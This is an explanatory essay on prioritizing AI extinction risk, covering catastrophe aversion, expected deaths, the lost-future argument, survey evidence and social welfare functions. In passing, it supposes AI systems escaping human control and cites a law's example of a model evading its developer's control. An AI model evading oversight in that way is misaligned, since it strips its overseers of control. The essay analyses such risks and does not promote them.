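# Catastrophe aversion and the lost-future argument as reasons to prioritize AI extinction risk

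## Three reasons to prioritize AI extinction risk

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, either because AI systems escape human control or because people use them to do enormous harm. In 2023 several hundred AI researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by international experts, quotes the statement when discussing what might happen if people lost control of AI. The signatories gave no reason for singling out extinction, but they could point to the number of people who would die, to their all dying together, or to the generations who would never live. Advocates often treat these as a single reason, although they rest on different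 premises.

An Austrian accident helps to separate them. On 11 November 2000, a fire on a train carrying skiers through a mountain tunnel at Kaprun killed 155 people. The chancellor announced national mourning that afternoon, according to DW's *Chronology of the Kaprun Tragedy* (2004). The Christian Science Monitor's *Austria ponders tragedy's lesson* quoted a Vienna newspaper that called the fire the nation's "worst catastrophe since 1945". Road accidents in Austria killed 976 people that same year, according to IRTAD's *Road Safety Annual Report 2011* (2012).

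The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson opens his 2020 article *Catastrophic Risk* with this contrast. (He misdates the fire to 2010 and so compares it with that year's road toll of 552, then the lowest on record. The contrast is sharper with the correct year.) He remarks that few people would call a year's road deaths a catastrophe. He then asks whether it is worse for 155 people to die in one accident than in a hundred accidents over four months, and whether society should respond differently to the two risks.

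Austria survived the Kaprun fire. Investigators traced it to a faulty heater, relatives and survivors marked the anniversary with a silent protest, and prosecutors put sixteen people on trial. If a single event killed every human being, the death toll would be as high as possible, with every death occurring in the same event; nobody would be left to mourn or investigate; and nobody would have children. Each of these three differences is a separate reason to prioritize extinction risk.

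### Expected deaths and the three reasons

Kaprun has already happened, whereas extinction is only a risk. Comparing risks requires a measure that combines how many people might die with how likely that is. The usual measure is expected deaths, which is the sum of the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. Stefánsson gives a simplified version of the Austrian case. Suppose that exactly one person dies on the roads every day, and that on any day there is a 1 in 155 chance of a train accident that kills 155 people. The roads and the trains then each cause one expected death a day, since 155 × 1/155 = 1.

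The pattern of deaths is still very different. The roads kill 365 people every year. The trains kill 365 a year on average, but in about one year in eleven no one would die, and in about one year in eleven at least 775 passengers would. In Stefánsson's more extreme pair, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected death toll as one certain death.

Someone who would rather live with the roads in this example than with the trains is catastrophe averse. Catastrophe aversion means preferring, between risks with the same expected number of deaths, the one whose deaths are less concentrated. The premium for concentration is the extra weight such a person gives to deaths because they happen together. On this view, an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would be worse than the same number of separate deaths, and efforts to prevent it should reflect the difference.

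According to the present-lives argument, the expected deaths of people alive today are enough to justify large efforts to reduce AI extinction risk, even if catastrophes get no extra weight. Each expected death counts once, as it might for a road safety agency, whether the deaths would come on one day or over fifty years. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance that all of them die comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and many people who worry about AI think the chance is far higher. The argument depends on how large the risk is and how much a given effort would reduce it.

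According to the lost-future argument, extinction is far worse than other disasters because it prevents all later lives and value. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this idea famous by comparing a war that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how extinction risk affects people's willingness to wait, starts from the same intuition. Extinction seems a greater loss than all the individual lives combined because human history and heritage would also be lost, along with a possibly glorious future. The study adds that people who care about their descendants can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but that extinction removes this hedge. Ethicists disagree about whether the lost future matters and, if so, how much.

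### The badness of an event as a sum

A simple piece of bookkeeping keeps the reasons apart. Write the badness of an event as

> deaths counted singly + premium for concentration + value of the lost future

and measure all of it in a common unit, the badness of one death that happens on its own. For Austria's roads in 2000 the sum is 976 + 0 + 0. For Kaprun it is 155, plus whatever premium one thinks right, plus nothing for the future, since Austria carried on. Anyone who holds that the fire was worse than the whole year's road deaths must therefore believe in a premium of more than 821, which means that a death in the tunnel weighed over six times as much as a death on the road. National mourning does not commit a country to that belief. People can mourn a shocking event without ranking it above a larger loss that they have grown used to.

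To evaluate a risk, one multiplies the sum for each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. The premium may be zero, and it would be negative for someone who preferred deaths to happen together.

The value of the lost future needs a more careful definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, identifies the value of humanity's future with the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. The painless condition excludes the suffering caused by the event itself. But this quantity still includes the remaining years of everyone now alive, whom the sum has already counted among the deaths. To avoid counting them twice, the last term has to cover only what would have come after them or apart from them. This term is large only if that future is lost. It is close to zero after a disaster from which humanity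 recovers, unless the disaster leaves people more exposed to a later and final one.

### Why the reasons are hard to keep apart

If AI killed everyone, billions of people would die, any extra weight given to catastrophes would apply in full, and humanity's whole future would be lost. A person who fears that outcome can therefore be moved by all three reasons without asking which one justifies their concern. Two people may agree that preventing extinction should come first and still disagree about other questions, such as what to do about a disaster that kills a million people.

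The word "catastrophic" makes matters worse, because it is used for events of very different sizes. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion, "arising from a single incident" in which a model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The Kaprun fire killed three times that many people. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Californian law has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. Yet *AI Governance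 to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "catastrophic harm" for all the outcomes it wants to avoid, from weapons of mass destruction and great-power war to a loss of control that ends in extinction. The largest event covered by one of these usages would kill more than a hundred million times as many people as the smallest event covered by the other.

Scholars don't agree on what "catastrophic" means either, and Stefánsson compares several definitions. Under Martin Peterson's, an outcome is catastrophic when its value falls below some threshold, so whether 155 road deaths qualify depends on whether they count as a single outcome. Perhaps they should if a higher speed limit caused them all. Richard Posner reserves the word for harm so great and sudden that it seems to break with the events before it, which includes the tunnel fire but not the road deaths. Economists who follow Ralph Keeney apply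 the term to risks instead of outcomes. They call one risk more catastrophic than another when the same expected deaths are more concentrated, and only this usage isolates the extra weight given to concentration.

Specialists use "existential" to cover more than extinction. "Tail risk", a term from statistics and finance, refers to the rare and extreme outcomes at the thin end of a probability distribution. Extinction is one of these outcomes, because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh observes in *Extinction of the human species*, it would take events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent. But the term only describes how unlikely an outcome is and how far it is from normal. It doesn't specify whether the outcome is bad because of the deaths, because they happen together, or because of the loss of what would have followed.

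### Four kinds of harm

Humans could go extinct because everyone is killed, which is the possibility most writing on AI focuses on, or because births stop. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers scenarios in which everyone is killed and explicitly excludes infertility and falling birth rates. That exclusion is harmless for the paper's purpose, but extinction without killings matters here because it would eliminate humanity's future without adding to the death toll.

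An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, whether or not everyone dies. Greaves gives examples in which people survive. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level that never rebuilds advanced civilization, or a totalitarian regime might use technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. She points out that in such cases most of the loss is spread across the whole future rather than concentrated in the event itself. Nobody living shortly after the takeover could therefore be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, since the regime might still fall.

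Conversely, Greaves argues that human extinction need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if other intelligent and sentient beings, possibly AI, replace humans and live well. Many people will resist that conclusion, and the humans who died in the process would still count toward the death toll.

A mass-casualty AI disaster is an event caused or enabled by AI that kills many people but does not cause human extinction. These disasters could range from a cyberattack that kills sixty hospital patients to an engineered pandemic on the scale of the Spanish flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people by the estimate Stefánsson cites. Such a disaster would also be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never recovered.

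Diffuse harms reach people separately, through many small events. Road deaths are the standard example, and IRTAD estimates that there were at least 1.3 million worldwide in 2010. For AI, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's target with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The law's single-incident rule excludes more than that contrast suggests. If an AI system contributed to sixty deaths in sixty unconnected incidents, the deaths would fall outside the law's definition, even if the same flaw contributed to them all. They also count as diffuse here, because the classification depends on how the deaths occur, not on whether they share a cause.

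| Kind of harm | Deaths counted singly | Premium for concentration, if there is one | Value of the lost future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction in which AI kills everyone | About eight billion | At its greatest | The whole of it |
| Existential catastrophe with few deaths | Few | Little or none | Most of it |
| Mass-casualty AI disaster with recovery | Dozens to billions | Grows with the toll | Close to none |
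| Diffuse harms | Possibly millions | None | Usually none |

The values people put into the sum affect how they use limited money and attention. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records the complaint that heavy attention to existential risk draws attention away from more concrete harms. A reply based on the lost future gives extinction a special status but offers little reason to prioritize a disaster that kills a million people and is then over. A reply based on how concentrated the deaths are would also prioritize that disaster over a million scattered deaths.

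Which of the three terms supports the claimed priority of AI extinction risk? If deaths concentrated in one event deserve no extra weight, does anything still justify prioritizing a mass-casualty AI disaster over diffuse harms that kill as many people?

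## The case for giving deaths that happen together extra weight

The Austrian comparison was between a single fire and deaths that came one at a time, so it was clear which risk was more concentrated. But most risks have many possible death tolls, from none to thousands, so ranking them by concentration requires a definition of the term.

### Keeney's definition and the exponent γ

Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) gave the first formal definition of when one risk is more catastrophic than another. In Stefánsson's simple version, each risk kills either nobody or a known number of people. Suppose one risk has probability p of killing k people and another has probability p′ of killing k′. The first is more catastrophic if the expected deaths are equal (pk = p′k′) and k is larger than k′. So a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths is more catastrophic than a one-in-ten chance of ten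 deaths. Keeney held expected deaths equal, since otherwise someone might prefer one risk simply because it would kill fewer people on average.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, extended the definition to risks with any number of possible tolls. They use the idea of a mean-preserving spread, which is a change that moves probability away from middling outcomes towards more extreme ones on both sides while leaving the average where it was. Their illustration is the practice of keeping the President and Vice President of the United States on separate planes. If every flight had a 1 in 100 chance of crashing (far too high, but convenient), the possible outcomes would look like this:

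| Deaths | Separate planes | Same plane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.01% | 99% |
| One | 1.98% | 0% |
| Two | 0.01% | 1% |

Both columns come to 0.02 expected deaths, and each man has a 1 percent chance of dying either way. Putting them on one plane eliminates the 1.98 percent chance that only one dies, adding half of it to the chance that neither dies and half to the chance that both do. This makes it slightly more likely that both survive and a hundred times more likely that both die. A catastrophe-averse planner therefore prefers separate planes. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) proved that when two people's individual chances of dying stay fixed, the risk becomes more catastrophic if and only if their fates become more correlated.

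Analysts usually express the strength of catastrophe aversion with a formula that rates an event with d deaths as d to the power γ. A planner with γ above 1 is catastrophe averse, one with γ equal to 1 is neutral, and one with γ below 1 is catastrophe accepting, which means preferring the more concentrated risk. The premium for concentration is d to the power γ minus d. At γ = 1.2, the 155 deaths at Kaprun count for as much as 425 separate deaths, so the premium is 270. If each of that year's 976 road deaths happened alone, the fire outweighs them only when γ is about 1.37 or higher.

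Two planners can both be averse to catastrophe and still disagree about which of two risks is worse. Suppose one risk is an even chance of 20 deaths, and the other is nine certain deaths plus a 1 percent chance of 100 more. Both have ten expected deaths, but neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other, so Rheinberger and Treich's definition doesn't rank them. A planner with exponent γ = 2 finds the even chance very slightly worse (200 against 199). With γ = 3, the other risk is more than three times as bad, because a higher exponent gives more weight to the small chance of 109 deaths.

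### What the extra weight might be for

In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued for giving catastrophic losses extra weight, using three imaginary environmental problems that Rheinberger and Treich reproduce. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Each has 200 expected deaths, so an agency that counted all expected deaths equally would pay the same to eliminate any of them. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because he thought losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population at the time, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. He wanted cost-benefit analysis to include this extra weight. He also worried that governments would give the first problem the lowest priority, since people often neglect very unlikely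 dangers.

The formula shows how quickly the ranking changes with the exponent. The figures are in units of one separate death. The lowest exponent is an estimate from a road-accident survey discussed below.

| Problem | γ = 0.84 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.1 | γ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths | 9 | 200 | 1,350 | 9,100 |
| Even chance of 400 deaths | 77 | 200 | 364 | 663 |
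| 200 certain deaths | 86 | 200 | 340 | 577 |

Most people who share Sunstein's judgment about the first problem are probably thinking of what would happen to the United States. The other two problems help to test this. Someone who objects to concentration itself should also prefer, at least slightly, to eliminate the even chance of 400 deaths rather than the 200 certain ones. If someone is indifferent between those two but still insists on dealing with the first problem, they must be responding to a harm that begins somewhere between 400 deaths and 200 million.

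An obvious possible reason to give deaths that happen together extra weight is that they can cause social collapse. Rheinberger and Treich observe that courts would probably not be operating after a large asteroid strike, and that the Maldives could hardly insure themselves against the sinking of their own islands. Ordinary disasters leave most people unharmed and able to help. Zeckhauser (1996) describes insurance and government relief in *The Economics of Catastrophes* as arrangements through which other people share the victims' losses. When a disaster strikes most of a country at once, few people are left to share them. Two hundred million deaths spread over a century would strain hospitals, food supplies and government far less than the same number at once.

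The risk of social collapse is a strong reason to fear very large disasters, but it does not require giving extra weight to deaths that happen together. An analyst can estimate the further deaths from hunger and untreated illness, the years of disorder and the lasting poverty, and add them to the total. Stefánsson similarly writes that destabilization is often what makes a loss catastrophic, and that Keeney's "fatality" may therefore have to cover the whole loss of welfare. Giving the deaths extra weight as well would count the collapse twice. The harm of collapse also falls on survivors, so a disaster that killed half of humanity could be much worse than its death toll suggests. If AI killed everyone, there would be no survivors to suffer that harm. Collapse therefore gives no reason to weight the deaths in an extinction more heavily than deaths elsewhere.

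Grief can even be a reason to prefer that deaths happen together. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has a hidden defect. He thought they should all board the same one. Each person's chance of surviving is the same however they split up, but if they travel together there is almost no chance that one of them will be left to mourn the others. The same probabilities apply to the President and Vice President, but it makes sense for them to fly separately because the government wants at least one of them alive to govern, while the family wants nobody left alone. Neither preference depends on how bad it is, in itself, for deaths to occur in the same event.

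Dread is a different kind of harm, because people suffer from it before anything happens and even if nothing ever does. Americans treated a 1994 USAir crash that killed about 130 people as a catastrophe, but not the thousand or so road deaths of the same week. Zeckhauser calls this the "catastrophe mentality" and regards it as a mistake about the losses themselves. But he counts people's anxiety beforehand, and their haunting memories and distress for the victims afterwards, as losses in their own right. These are harms to living people and can be counted separately from the deaths.

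Public reactions to deaths follow publicity more closely than death tolls. Zeckhauser notes that the murder of one priest in Haiti in 1994 influenced American foreign policy more than the massacre of hundreds of thousands of people in Rwanda. A survey by Mirta Galesic and Rocio Garcia-Retamero found that fear stopped growing once an event killed about a hundred people. If that is right, dread would add little more to the case for preventing extinction than to the case for preventing a plane crash.

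People can also dread a death because of its cause instead of the number who die. Huang (2020) cites a survey in which people weighted deaths caused by software bugs in self-driving cars about four times as heavily as deaths caused by conventional cars, and deaths caused by hacking 5.5 times as heavily. People who feel this way would give AI disasters extra weight even if the victims died one at a time in different cities, so their feelings are not evidence of catastrophe aversion.

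In 2004, the judge Richard Posner estimated that preventing human extinction in the year 2100 would be worth $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. He deliberately kept this value of a statistical life (the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death) high to reflect the horror of extinction. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. If horror accounts for the whole difference, each death in an extinction counts three and a half times as much as an ordinary death. The formula gives that result at γ = 1.05, a much weaker aversion than is needed to rank Kaprun above the Austrian roads.

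Governments may also cause deaths by acting on public dread. Zeckhauser blames the catastrophe mentality for the end of new nuclear construction in the United States, which left the country relying on coal power that he judged more dangerous. Deaths from coal smoke are dispersed, and doctors can rarely trace one to a power station. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and fatal highway crashes rose.

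Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic cite that last example in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* (2013) as part of the view they dispute. They argue that it is rational to fear deaths that happen together because such deaths shrink a population more over time. In their simplest illustration, 40 people are divided equally among four age groups, and only the ten young adults have children. One risk kills five of the young adults at once, while the other kills one in each of five successive periods. Both populations end up at 30, but the first gets there much sooner and, by their count, loses 20 more people-years (one person alive for one year).

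They then ran larger simulations. In a group of 160 people, half of one age group died immediately, or the same number died over ten years. More people-years were usually lost when the deaths were immediate, especially if the victims were children or young adults. For older victims, the difference was smaller and sometimes reversed. When they simulated the 2010 American population losing a fifth of one age group, immediate deaths led to a greater loss whichever age group died, and the difference lasted for at least a hundred years.

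Much of the result comes from timing. All the victims of the sudden event die at the start, while some victims of the slow one live for nine more years and may have children in that time. Leaving births aside, 100 deaths at the start of a decade take away 450 more years of life than ten deaths a year. If the sudden event came at the end of the decade, 450 fewer years would be lost than in the slow one. Since both simulated risks kill the same total number for certain, neither is a spread of the other, and a planner who is catastrophe averse in Rheinberger and Treich's sense would be indifferent between them. Bodemer and colleagues measured years of life and missing descendants. Anyone who cares about those can count them directly, and missing descendants are already part of the lost-future argument on a small scale.

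A planner could accept all this and still hold that a death is worse because it happens alongside many others. Collapse, dread and lost births are not evidence for or against this view. Some governments have written a similar view into their safety rules.

### How safety regulators build in a premium

The practice of giving extra weight to deaths that happen together comes from the nuclear industry. Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, traces one form of it to the early safety expert Farmer, who introduced it along with a diagram of accident risks. In the 1970s, nuclear engineers argued that society must be catastrophe averse because people seemed to accept everyday hazards but worry about rare disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that the public appeared to accept more harm from many small accidents than from a few severe ones.

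Regulators in several European countries now use frequency-number lines to judge plants. A plant's curve shows, for each number of deaths d, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least d people. Deaths are on the horizontal axis and frequency is on the vertical, and both axes rise in powers of ten. The regulator draws a sloping line across the graph and treats the plant as tolerable only if its curve never rises above the line.

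If the line has a slope of 1, accidents that kill 100 or more people may happen a tenth as often as accidents that kill 10 or more, so the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the death toll. With a slope of 2, the larger accidents may happen only a hundredth as often. A regulator that sets any slope steeper than 1 is catastrophe averse.

Suppose a regulator uses a line with slope 2, which allows accidents with ten or more deaths at most once in 1,000 years and accidents with 100 or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years. A plant where an accident kills exactly ten people every 1,000 years on average would just pass. A plant where an accident kills exactly 100 people every 50,000 years on average would fail, although its expected death toll is a fifth as large. Both would pass under a line with slope 1 and the same limit for ten deaths.

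Whether a plant passes also depends only on the single point where its curve comes closest to the limit line or rises furthest above it, as Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander showed in 1997. A plant could therefore have many accidents of different sizes, all just within the limit, and pass, while a much safer plant fails because of one rare accident. Regulators could instead apply the γ formula to every possible accident, multiply each result by its probability and add them up. Rheinberger and Treich consider all these tolerability limits poorly grounded in theory. They also point out that the premium disappears once regulators have ruled out the intolerable options, because they compare the rest by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts every expected death alike.

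Regulators who defend the extra weight usually say they are reflecting society's aversion to large accidents. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, found this reasoning in numerous official guidelines, but no supporting evidence that ordinary people want such a policy. For more than forty years, researchers have been testing whether the public has this aversion.

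### Whether the public shares the attitude

Most of the evidence suggests that people don't give extra weight to deaths that happen together. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from surveys in which people made choices about other people's lives. Thirteen showed catastrophe acceptance, three showed aversion and three were mixed.

For *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70 percent chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have lowered expected deaths by 10 percent. In 1995, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked about this more directly in a survey of 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20 percent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single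 accident were worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. Asked about a fixed safety budget, 23 percent wanted to spend it on large accidents.

These answers may reflect a suspicion of negligence rather than a preference for concentrated deaths, just as dread can be mistaken for an aversion to them. A railway that kills people in one accident after another is probably badly run, and passengers can expect more accidents to follow. Slovic and colleagues argued more generally that accidents are signals of future trouble, so no formula based only on the number of deaths can capture how much an accident matters to society. Participants in Rheinberger's experiments explained that they would hold the authorities accountable for repeated small accidents but regarded a rare large one as chance.

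Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott found the opposite in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982). They asked 118 people to imagine a group of 100. Society could sacrifice one member, as yet unidentified, or let each run an independent 1 in 100 risk of death. The expected number of deaths is one either way, and 100 of the 118 approved of the sacrifice. By the definition they were catastrophe averse, though the catastrophe they avoided was small. Under the independent risks, there is a 26 percent chance that two or more people die and a 37 percent chance that nobody does. When Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin repeated the question in 1988, 42 of 53 participants preferred the independent risks.

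Keller and Sarin also asked their participants to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. If everyone received the same dose, each islander would have a 10 percent chance of dying. If only the 50 northerners received it, their chance would fall to 5 percent and the southerners' would stay at 15 percent. Ten deaths are expected in either case, but equal doses produce a slightly more catastrophic distribution, with a variance of 9 rather than 8.75. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. This is not strong evidence of catastrophe acceptance, because the two distributions are nearly identical and participants almost always chose the option that they also called fairer. They were evidently choosing based on fairness, which often conflicts with avoiding catastrophe.

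The clearest sign of catastrophe aversion in a large survey concerns nuclear power. In 2006 Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues asked respondents to choose between ways of reducing the risks of electricity generation, including the risk of a nuclear accident that would kill between 4,000 and 20,000 people. Respondents paid attention to the number of deaths and largely ignored how likely an accident was. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe aversion and suggest that dread of nuclear power helps to explain it. But people who ignore probabilities will look averse to any rare disaster, whether or not they think deaths are worse when they happen together. The remaining study with an averse result, by Philippe Hubert and colleagues, questioned only 22 senior French officials, who were responsible for local safety.

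Rheinberger studied road accidents, a much more familiar danger. He varied how often accidents happened and how many people they killed, and estimated γ at 0.84 from participants' choices. At that value, ten people who die together count for about as much as seven who die separately. In a second task, he asked participants to adjust one gamble until it seemed as bad as another, with up to 100 deaths at stake. Most choices again implied an exponent below 1. Specialists in natural and technical hazards were no more averse to catastrophes than lay people. Marcus Abrahamsson and Henrik Johansson had used the same method in 2006 with up to 1,000 deaths, and most of their participants also had exponents below 1. In Sweden, Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues found in 2012 that the public preferred to prevent frequent single deaths, whereas about 40 percent of administrators were on each side and the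 rest were indifferent.

More recent work does not support the claim that the public is averse to catastrophes either. In experiments published in 2018 in *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations*, participants chose how to rescue people from imaginary fires, air crashes and accidents at sea, and they tended to prefer the riskier methods. Manghi and Di Cagno (2025), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, use "shared burden effect" to mean a tendency to treat a danger as less severe when others face it too. They cite studies in which people were less willing to buy earthquake insurance when the risk was described as affecting the whole community. These people were deciding about their own money and may have expected the government to help after a shared disaster, so this is at best indirect evidence about how people view deaths.

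All the surveys about deaths share some weaknesses. The choices are hypothetical, few participants have ever had to decide public policy, and researchers usually tell them to ignore costs. Small changes of wording can also reverse the result. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 experiment, participants chose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain program, but when they were described as deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble. James Druckman mentioned both lives and deaths in a 2001 version, and 43 percent chose the certain program. Kjær and Nielsen (2016), in *An investigation into procedure (in)variance in the valuation of mortality risk reductions*, found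 that people wanted public safety measures much more when the benefit was described as deaths avoided than when the same benefit was described as a reduction in risk.

Most of the surveys also involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. One exception, Baruch Fischhoff's 1983 survey, went up to 100,000, and at least 70 percent of participants chose the gamble over the certain loss in every version. Sunstein's own ranking exercise went up to 200 million and also showed catastrophe acceptance, as he had feared. People may answer this way because they cannot feel the difference between a large number of deaths and an even larger one, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what a government ought to do.

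Extending the estimates from road accidents to all of humanity is riskier still, because the choice of exponent matters far more at that scale. In an accident that kills ten people, the deaths would count as much as about 7 separate deaths at γ = 0.84 and about 13 at γ = 1.1. If all eight billion people alive died, the same exponents would give about 210 million and 78 billion.

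## What theories of social welfare say about deaths that happen together

Even if surveys had found that most people want to give extra weight to deaths that happen together, a government would still have to decide whether they were right. Economists and philosophers approach that question with social welfare functions, which are rules that give a policy a single score based on everyone's well-being in each possible outcome and the probability of each outcome. Each function represents a moral view, so its scores show how someone with that view should judge concentrated deaths.

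In this literature, deaths happen "together" if they occur in the same possible outcome. Rheinberger and Treich count the deaths in each outcome, regardless of whether they happened in the same place, at the same time or from the same cause. Concentration matters only when the death toll is uncertain. If 155 deaths are certain, every function below gives a tunnel fire that kills 155 people the same score as 155 road accidents that kill one person each.

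### Two people and a coin

Rheinberger and Treich compare the main functions with an example that goes back to the economist Peter Diamond. Two people face a coin toss. In situation A, both live if the coin lands heads and both die if it lands tails. In B, exactly one dies, and the coin decides who. In C, the second person dies however the coin lands. The expected number of deaths is one in all three, but only in A can both people die, so A is the most catastrophic. Let a life be worth 1 and a death 0.

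A utilitarian adds up everyone's well-being and takes the average over the possible outcomes. In A the total is 2 or 0 with equal probability, and in B and C it is always 1, so all three score 1.

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. So before adding up well-being, they transform it with a concave function, such as the square root, which rises ever more slowly. They disagree about when to do this. An ex post prioritarian transforms the well-being each person ends up with in each outcome. In every situation, on average one person lives and one dies, so the three again score the same. An ex ante prioritarian first works out each person's expected well-being and then transforms that. In A and B both people expect 0.5, whose square root is about 0.71, so the total is 1.41. In C one expects 1 and the other 0, so the total is 1. The ex ante prioritarian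 objects to C because the second person has no chance of surviving, but is indifferent between A and B because each person's prospects are the same in both.

None of these three views supports a premium for concentration. The economist Marc Fleurbaey's view, in *Assessing risky social situations* (2010), does distinguish A from B. He scores each outcome by its equally distributed equivalent, the level of well-being that would be just as good as the actual outcome if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of those levels. With the square root, the level is found by averaging the square roots of well-being and squaring the result. When both people live it is 1, and when both die it is 0, so A scores 0.5. When one lives and the other dies, the average of the square roots is 0.5 and the level is 0.25, so B and C score 0.25.

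This is because A never leaves one person worse off than the other. Someone who cares about equal outcomes will prefer that people live or die together, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion. The legal scholar Matthew Adler gives a less stark example in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025). Raj and Sadie each have an even chance of surviving, and whoever dies has still had a life of some value, though a shorter one. The policy scores 85 if their fates are the same, 83 if they are independent and 81 if exactly one of them survives.

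In a large population, the square-root version substantially discounts deaths that happen together. If one person dies and everyone else lives, the loss per person is almost two units of well-being divided by the size of the population. If everyone dies, the loss is one unit per person, so each death in an extinction would count about half as much as a death on its own. A stronger aversion to inequality would reduce the weight of each death in an extinction further.

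### Functions that do produce a premium

The square root can also produce the opposite ranking. In *Evaluating risky prospects* (2014), the philosopher Luc Bovens imagines a government that can afford to regulate only some raw foods. One food might cause a rare outbreak that kills everyone who eats it, while another causes isolated deaths. Bovens shows that an analyst who wants to avoid the outbreak can average well-being within each outcome and then apply the square root across outcomes. Applied to the coin toss, this method gives A 0.25 and B 0.5, the reverse of Fleurbaey's scores.

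Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) examined several such functions. *Fatality Risk Regulation* (Hammitt and Treich, 2021) reports their general result that a planner who adds up well-being in each outcome and then transforms the total is catastrophe averse if and only if the transformation is concave. The γ formula with an exponent above 1 belongs to this family.

Bovens doesn't think there is one correct ranking of A and B. He suggests that an analyst may care most about avoiding the catastrophe when the worst outcome is death, but that inequality may matter more when the worst outcome is financial ruin. This shows that catastrophe aversion is coherent, but gives people who don't already share it little reason to adopt it.

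In 2008 Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber proposed another function that allows for catastrophe aversion. For two people with well-being u₁ and u₂, it scores an outcome as

> [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)] / ε

and a larger population adds one more bracket per person. A positive ε makes the planner catastrophe averse. With ε = 0.5, an outcome in which both live scores 1.5, one in which only one lives scores 1, and one in which both die scores 0. Losing the last survivor therefore costs twice as much as losing the first victim. A scores 0.75 on average, below B and C at 1.

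| Function | A: same fate | B: coin picks who dies | C: second person dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarian, square root | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian, square root | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Fleurbaey, square root | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bovens's catastrophe avoider, square root | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bommier and Zuber, ε = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

(Scores are comparable only within a row.)

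Bommier and Zuber's premium gives strange results in large populations. Even with ε as low as 0.01, killing all but 1,000 of eight billion people would count as less than a hundredth of one percent as bad as killing everyone. Unless ε is extremely small, almost the whole premium attaches to the deaths of the last few survivors, and a disaster that killed half of humanity would count for almost nothing.

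### Keeney's conflict

A planner who wants to avoid large death tolls may have to distribute risk unfairly. Keeney proved this in 1980 for independent risks, where one person's death doesn't make another's more or less likely. Stefánsson illustrates the conflict with Ann and Bob, the only two doctors in a remote village. In the first option, Ann dies for certain and Bob is safe. In the second, each has an independent 0.5 risk of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both options, and the second is fairer to Ann. But the second also has a 0.25 chance of killing both doctors, which can't happen in the first.

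(As with social collapse, a planner can count the harm to the other villagers separately.)

Hammitt and Treich give a version with many people. If each of N people has an independent 1/N chance of dying, one death is expected, and when N is large there is about an 8 percent chance of three or more. If two people each have a 1/2 chance and the rest are safe, one death is again expected, but at most two people can die. A catastrophe-averse planner prefers to put the two people in danger. Ex ante prioritarians prefer the equal risks, so they are catastrophe accepting when risks are independent, even though they were indifferent between A and B.

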